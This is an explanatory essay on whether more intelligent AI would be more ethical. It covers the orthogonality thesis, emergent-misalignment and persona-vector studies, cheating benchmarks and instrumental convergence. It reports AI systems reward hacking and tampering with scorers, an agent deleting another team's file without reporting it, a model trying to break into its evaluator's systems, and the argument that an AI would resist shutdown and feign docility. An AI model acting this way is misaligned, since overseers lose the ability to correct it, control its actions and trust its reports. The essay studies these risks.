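Even an ethical AI might not extend its concern to humans. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, responds to the economist Scott Sumner, who sees a pattern of more intelligent agents being more ethical and is cautiously optimistic that it will continue in AI. The post's author is over 90 percent confident that whatever dominates the future will cooperate, using ethics at least as advanced as ours, but is much less sure that the cooperation will include humans.

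The post suggests looking at how people treat cats and chickens. Most people know about the ethical objections to factory farming but seem to respond more to the price of chicken. The author's impression is that greater wealth has done more for animals than greater intelligence has. Crime registers and charity records mainly show how people treat other people, while a superintelligence dealing with humans might be more like a human dealing with chickens.

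### If reason reveals moral truth

A critic who believes that reason leads to moral truth would reject how the worked example separates skill from concern. On this view, a mind that became skillful enough would come to care. The philosopher John Danaher calls this the motivating belief objection in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014).

The example can accommodate this if every mind's concern increases by 0.1 for each point of skill, on top of its starting concern. Humans who start at 1 would then have conduct of 1.1, 2.4 and 3.9 at the three levels of skill, instead of 1, 2 and 3. With noisy measurements and a narrow range of skill, a researcher might not notice the difference. But a machine that started at −1 would eventually become good. Its conduct would get worse until its skill reached 5, then improve, and become positive once its skill passed 10.

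This critic and the defenders could therefore agree on all the human data and still disagree about superintelligence. Even if the critic is right that a machine would eventually become good, the critic may be wrong to be relaxed about it, since in this version the machine becomes more dangerous first.

Danaher thinks a committed moral realist would reject Bostrom's suggestion that other desires might override moral beliefs, because moral beliefs are the most likely to overwhelm other motives. He finds it harder to rebut the suggestion that an agent could be very good at planning without having true moral beliefs. Bostrom also suggests that a superintelligence might have nothing resembling beliefs or desires, which Danaher struggles to imagine. Danaher has some sympathy for the realist's objection, but he thinks people should proceed as if the orthogonality thesis were true because the philosophy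 is unsettled and the stakes are so high.

Yudkowsky lists ways someone could hold that moral truth must motivate every mind and still account for the paperclip maximizer. They could say that it isn't truly intelligent, or that it doesn't truly understand morality, even if it can predict exactly what humans will say about it. Neither reply makes the machine any less dangerous. A critic who wants to predict its behavior has to claim that its goal would make it less capable, or that it would give up the goal as it learned more. Data on humans offer little help with either claim, because nearly all of those humans cared about other people to begin with.

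### Armstrong's scientists

Armstrong, by contrast, uses humans as evidence for the orthogonality thesis. The scientists at the start of his paper also include the left-wing Oppenheimer, the right-wing von Neumann, the "amoral" Wernher von Braun and the "vindictive" Newton. His examples of those capable of real evil include Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's program of lethal experiments on prisoners.

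Later he turns to human motives in general, noting that humanity includes religious saints, serial killers, firefighters, foot-fetishists, self-cannibals and the crowds who used to enjoy public executions. He thinks an AI's builders could copy such goals into it or alter them first. For example, they might start with the goals of a charity worker obsessed with saving lives in distant countries, and replace saving lives with making paperclips.

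Armstrong also points out that people will pursue almost anything as a means to something else. Someone with a gun to their head will carry out the gunman's plans in great detail and is no less intelligent for being threatened, and some employees have organized the logistics of genocide for a salary. He suggests combining the roles of gunman and victim in one AI, with a simple part that checks progress toward a goal and punishes a clever part whose goal is to survive. The system would then pursue whatever goal the simple part could measure.

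It is consistent for defenders to cite human examples while rejecting humans as a guide to minds in general, because showing that two traits can occur together takes less evidence than establishing a general law. One brilliant and cruel scientist is enough to prove that brilliance and cruelty can go together, at least at human levels of intelligence. A critic who wants a general law connecting intelligence with goodness needs more than a correlation within one species, particularly when the correlation may come from that species' own psychology.

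Armstrong's opening claims more than this defense supports. He takes his examples as a hint about how intelligence and morals correlate, but a handpicked list can't support a claim about correlation. Nearly everyone on the list is very intelligent, so it shows how much morals vary among intelligent people but not whether intelligent people differ from everyone else. The Swedish conviction data allow that comparison and show a clear difference in conduct. Armstrong's main argument doesn't depend on the list because it needs only possible cases.

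Armstrong argued only that an AI could have strange goals, but he concludes that people cannot rely on an agent being moral just because it is superintelligent. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people rely on many things without perfect certainty, such as the sun rising, so readers will naturally take his conclusion as a warning that the risk is large enough to matter in practice.

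Armstrong's appeal to human motives also depends on an expectation that is in tension with Bostrom's comparison with an alien. Armstrong thinks the first human-level AIs could have most human goals partly because human minds are the only working model of general intelligence we have. He writes that AI designs "are likely to be as human-similar as we can make them".

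## Whether today's AI systems belong with humans

Bostrom and Armstrong both accepted that some machines could resemble people. Bostrom's example was a digital copy of a human brain, though he warned that the copying or a later upgrade could corrupt its motives. Armstrong expected builders to imitate people as closely as they could. He also expected them to find human goals the easiest to try to give an AI, because these are "the easiest goals for us to understand".

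That expectation conflicts with Bostrom's claim that simple goals, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to give an AI than human-like values. Bostrom seems to have been thinking about how hard a goal is to specify, and Armstrong about how hard it is to understand. The way companies build language models has since proved each of them partly right.

A language model first learns to predict text, most of which people wrote. Nobody specifies any values at this stage, yet the model can continue a letter of condolence kindly or a ransom note menacingly. Developers then need comparatively little extra training to make it a polite and usually helpful assistant. Making the same model care only about sand would mean working against almost all the text it was trained on. So Bostrom's claim looks wrong for language models, at least about their behavior.

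The defenders' argument looks better at the next stage, reinforcement learning, when developers reward the model for results. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether the code is what the user needed, so developers often reward passing the tests. A model can earn that reward by writing good code or by tampering with the tests. Such cheating, called reward hacking, is now a common problem. It arises because simple targets are easier to set than the things people care about.

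### What models pick up from human text

To predict text well, a model has to infer what sort of person is writing. A man in a novel who sneers at waiters in chapter one will probably not be gentle with his children in chapter two. Human traits are correlated, and when training changes one trait in a model that has learned these correlations, others may change too.

Jan Betley and colleagues demonstrated something like this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes without mentioning them. Then they asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

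As a control, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a class on computer security. A model trained on those examples wrote the same insecure code but did not turn malicious elsewhere, so the code alone had not caused the malice. The models seem to have responded to what the code implied about whoever was writing it, much as a reader would.

Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, looked for such traits inside models in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They had two small open models answer questions under instructions to be evil and again under instructions to be good, then calculated the difference in average internal activity. When further training shifted a model's activity in the "evil" direction, the model behaved more maliciously, and the size of the shift was a good predictor of the increase. They found similar directions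 for flattery and making things up.

Reward hacking can also spread into other conduct. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. As with the insecure code, framing matters, and a model can learn to cheat without the wider misbehavior if its training instructions present cheating as acceptable.

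These results make language models look much more human-like than a sand-counting AI. But they concern how one vice goes with another, and the critics need a link between intelligence and virtue. A model probably wouldn't learn that link from text. A model that gets better at predicting text gets better at predicting what all kinds of people would write, including fools, bullies and murderers, so it can play both good and bad characters more convincingly. Later training largely determines which of these characters users meet.

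A critic might reply that human writing tends to pair good reasoning with decency, so a model playing a brilliant scientist would play a decent one. That is possible, but fiction has many brilliant villains, and neither Betley's team nor Chen's tested this claim.

### How far imitation goes

In *The space of minds* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks people go wrong when they reason about language models, which he has called ghosts, as if they were animals. Evolution shaped animals to survive in a dangerous world, often among rivals and allies, which gave them fear, anger, curiosity and a desire for status. Language models instead learn to imitate any kind of text and then to collect rewards on tasks. Companies also increasingly keep the versions that bring users back, which encourages flattery. Karpathy admits that the distinction is blurred, because the models have learned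 from so much that humans made.

His account suggests asking whether imitation would produce a given human trait in a model and whether the later rewards would preserve it. Imitation is likely to produce politeness, and the rewards are likely to preserve it because customers like it. Telling people they are wrong is also common enough in human writing for a model to pick up, but a model that learns to seek approval may lose the habit.

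Imitating people also differs from sharing their motives. A poker player who can predict a nervous opponent's bets does not become nervous. Language models are unusual, though, because their predictions are their behavior. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that a human brain has no straightforward way to turn a prediction of what someone else will say into speech, while a language model can output the word it predicts. For many purposes, a model that predicts what a kind person would say will act kindly, whatever is going on inside it. The lack of a kind motive would matter most in situations unlike any that people have written about.

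The essay is a dialogue with an imaginary optimist about artificial superintelligence, or ASI. The optimist points out that today's language models are not ruthless. The author agrees, and attributes this to the models getting nearly all their abilities from imitating humans, most of whom are not ruthless either. The author expects this to change.

An AI that could invent new sciences would need a way to pick useful actions out of a vast number of useless ones. The author thinks only two ways work in practice: imitating people who already know what to do, and searching for whatever actions would achieve a goal, as reinforcement learning and planning programs do. The author says this kind of search turns mild objectives into ruthless ones, so that "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". The author also argues that imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what humans already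 know, so superintelligence will have to come from search, either in a new kind of AI or in language models rebuilt to rely on search.

The claim that AI can improve only so far by imitating humans has become harder to defend as language models have improved, but the argument can still hold without most of it. If the improvement comes from more reward-based training, it falls under the author's second possibility. The step from search to ruthlessness is weaker, because humans also want things and plan how to get them, and most are not ruthless. The author attributes this to social instincts that evolution gave humans, and says nobody yet knows how to give a machine an equivalent. But language models may already have picked up a rough equivalent from human text, and commenters questioned the author about whether it could last.

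In the discussion below the essay, a commenter suggested that imitation might go further than the essay allows, and the author replied with a thought experiment. Suppose millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box and develop whole new fields of science. They would have had to keep retraining themselves on their own discoveries, using some test to decide which to keep. The author thinks the influence of that test would gradually outweigh whatever the models had absorbed from human writing.

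Another commenter saw a better than 50 percent chance that training a model to have a good character, and continuing that training as it learns, would be enough. The author doubted that good behavior would survive unlimited learning, and later added that character training also depends on human writing. If everyone who ever wrote "I'm gonna be honest" had then told a lie, training a model on a promise to be honest would teach it to lie. There is less reason to expect a model's promises to work as human promises do as it drifts further from human text.

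Humans have kept their social instincts through thirty thousand years of inventing new fields, but this does not refute the author's argument, because genes hold those instincts in place. A language model stores its social behavior in the same adjustable numbers as its knowledge. The sealed-box argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a human-like character would last through unlimited learning. It is a much weaker reason for alarm about the next few models, because developers will go on correcting them and training them on human text.

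### AI systems as their own reference class

If humans are a doubtful guide to AI, other AI systems might be a better one. Yudkowsky warned against treating AIs as a natural class, but today's language models are closer to one than the AIs he imagined, because developers train them on much the same text by similar methods.

The security company Gray Swan began publishing comparisons of AI systems' conduct in December 2026. One test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal, the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

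| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The models in these figures differ in much more than intelligence, so the low cheating rates of some of the most capable ones give critics of the orthogonality thesis only weak support. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than the older Claude Opus 5, perhaps because Anthropic made it smarter, trained it harder against cheating, or did both. Developers with the money to build the strongest models can also spend more on correcting their behavior. The 20 models also come from only a handful of companies, so they are not independent cases. The researchers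 who studied crime in Sweden could compare brothers. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to train models of several sizes on the same text with the same rewards, then count how often each one cheats.

The figures are also rough. Faisal gives Claude Opus 5.5 a wide confidence interval, 1.2 to 7.8 percent, but that uncertainty is small compared with the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined the question more directly in July 2026. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which models try to find a hidden string of characters by hacking within set limits. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, and the rate showed no clear trend as capability increased. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, in The Next Web, gives rates of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6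 Sol, over 475 runs each. Chance alone could easily produce differences that small. AISI concludes that training techniques strongly affect how much a model cheats. This is what one would expect if capability and conduct can vary independently, but the rates count only attempts that an automated monitor caught, and a more capable model might hide its attempts better.

A model's cheating rate can also change with what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34 percent still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. This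 could count as human-like, since people also copy their colleagues' bad habits. But it means a score from agents working alone may not reliably predict how the same model behaves in a team.

None of these tests reveals a model's final goal, just as conviction records don't reveal a person's. A model might cheat because it wants a high score, because it has misread the rules, or because training left it with a habit. When AISI questioned models about their own cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed, perhaps sincerely. A model that does not cheat might care about honesty, or it might have recognized that it was being tested.

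Models like these are a reasonable reference class for the same company's next language model, if it uses similar training, but a much poorer one for a superintelligence built by other means.

### The drive for dominance

Optimists can also argue that humans are the wrong reference class. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI will have no drive to dominate, because natural selection gave humans that drive and AI has not evolved. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, present this as a charge of anthropomorphism against people who fear power-hungry AI. The charge is fair against anyone who just assumes that clever machines will be ambitious. Defenders who tell Aaronson that human decency need not carry over to machines can't make that assumption, because the same objection applies to ambition.

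Bostrom's answer is the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that some things are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An AI that only wants to count sand will count more if nobody switches it off or changes its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both, even if it places no value on its own survival. Armstrong adds that more power would generally help too. Bostrom avoids calling these instrumental goals drives. He points out that people have no drive to fill out tax returns, but do it because not doing it would get in the way of other things they want.

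So LeCun and Zador could be right that AI will lack the drive and still be wrong about what it will do. Defenders can use this reply without contradicting themselves because it needs no evidence from human psychology. Critics could apply the same argument to kindness only in part. Armstrong counts cooperation among the things useful for most goals, but he notes that an AI would drop it once it stopped serving the AI's purpose.

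The thesis concerns what would be useful to an agent with goals about the future. It does not establish that a given AI has such goals, or that seeking power would be worth the risk of getting caught. AISI describes a small case that is consistent with the thesis. The institute had mistakenly given a model an impossible hacking task. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. It apparently did so because access might have helped it finish the task, so the attempt can be explained without assuming that it wanted access for its own sake.

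Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, answers LeCun and Zador differently by arguing that AI will evolve. AI systems vary, newer ones inherit features from older ones, and companies copy some and abandon others. Strictly speaking, these conditions are enough for natural selection. Hendrycks expects competition between companies to favor selfish and deceptive systems.

Boudry and Friederich challenge Hendrycks's argument about selection and leave instrumental convergence aside. They compare AI development to dog breeding, in which people decided which dogs could reproduce and many breeds turned out meek and obedient. They also argue that competition need not make products dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators insisted on it. They do not conclude that AI is safe, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army might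 select AI systems for lethality. Systems that copied themselves without human control could also face the kind of selection that Hendrycks fears.

The comparison with breeding works well against Hendrycks, but less well against an AI that understands how developers are selecting it and pretends to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so the argument risks becoming circular. Instrumental convergence avoids the circularity, because even a sand-counter with no selfish instincts would have a reason to look docile. If developers discovered its goal, they would change it, and less sand would get counted. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that a breeder "can act only on external and visible characters", and developers who choose between models by their answers and test scores are mostly in the same position.
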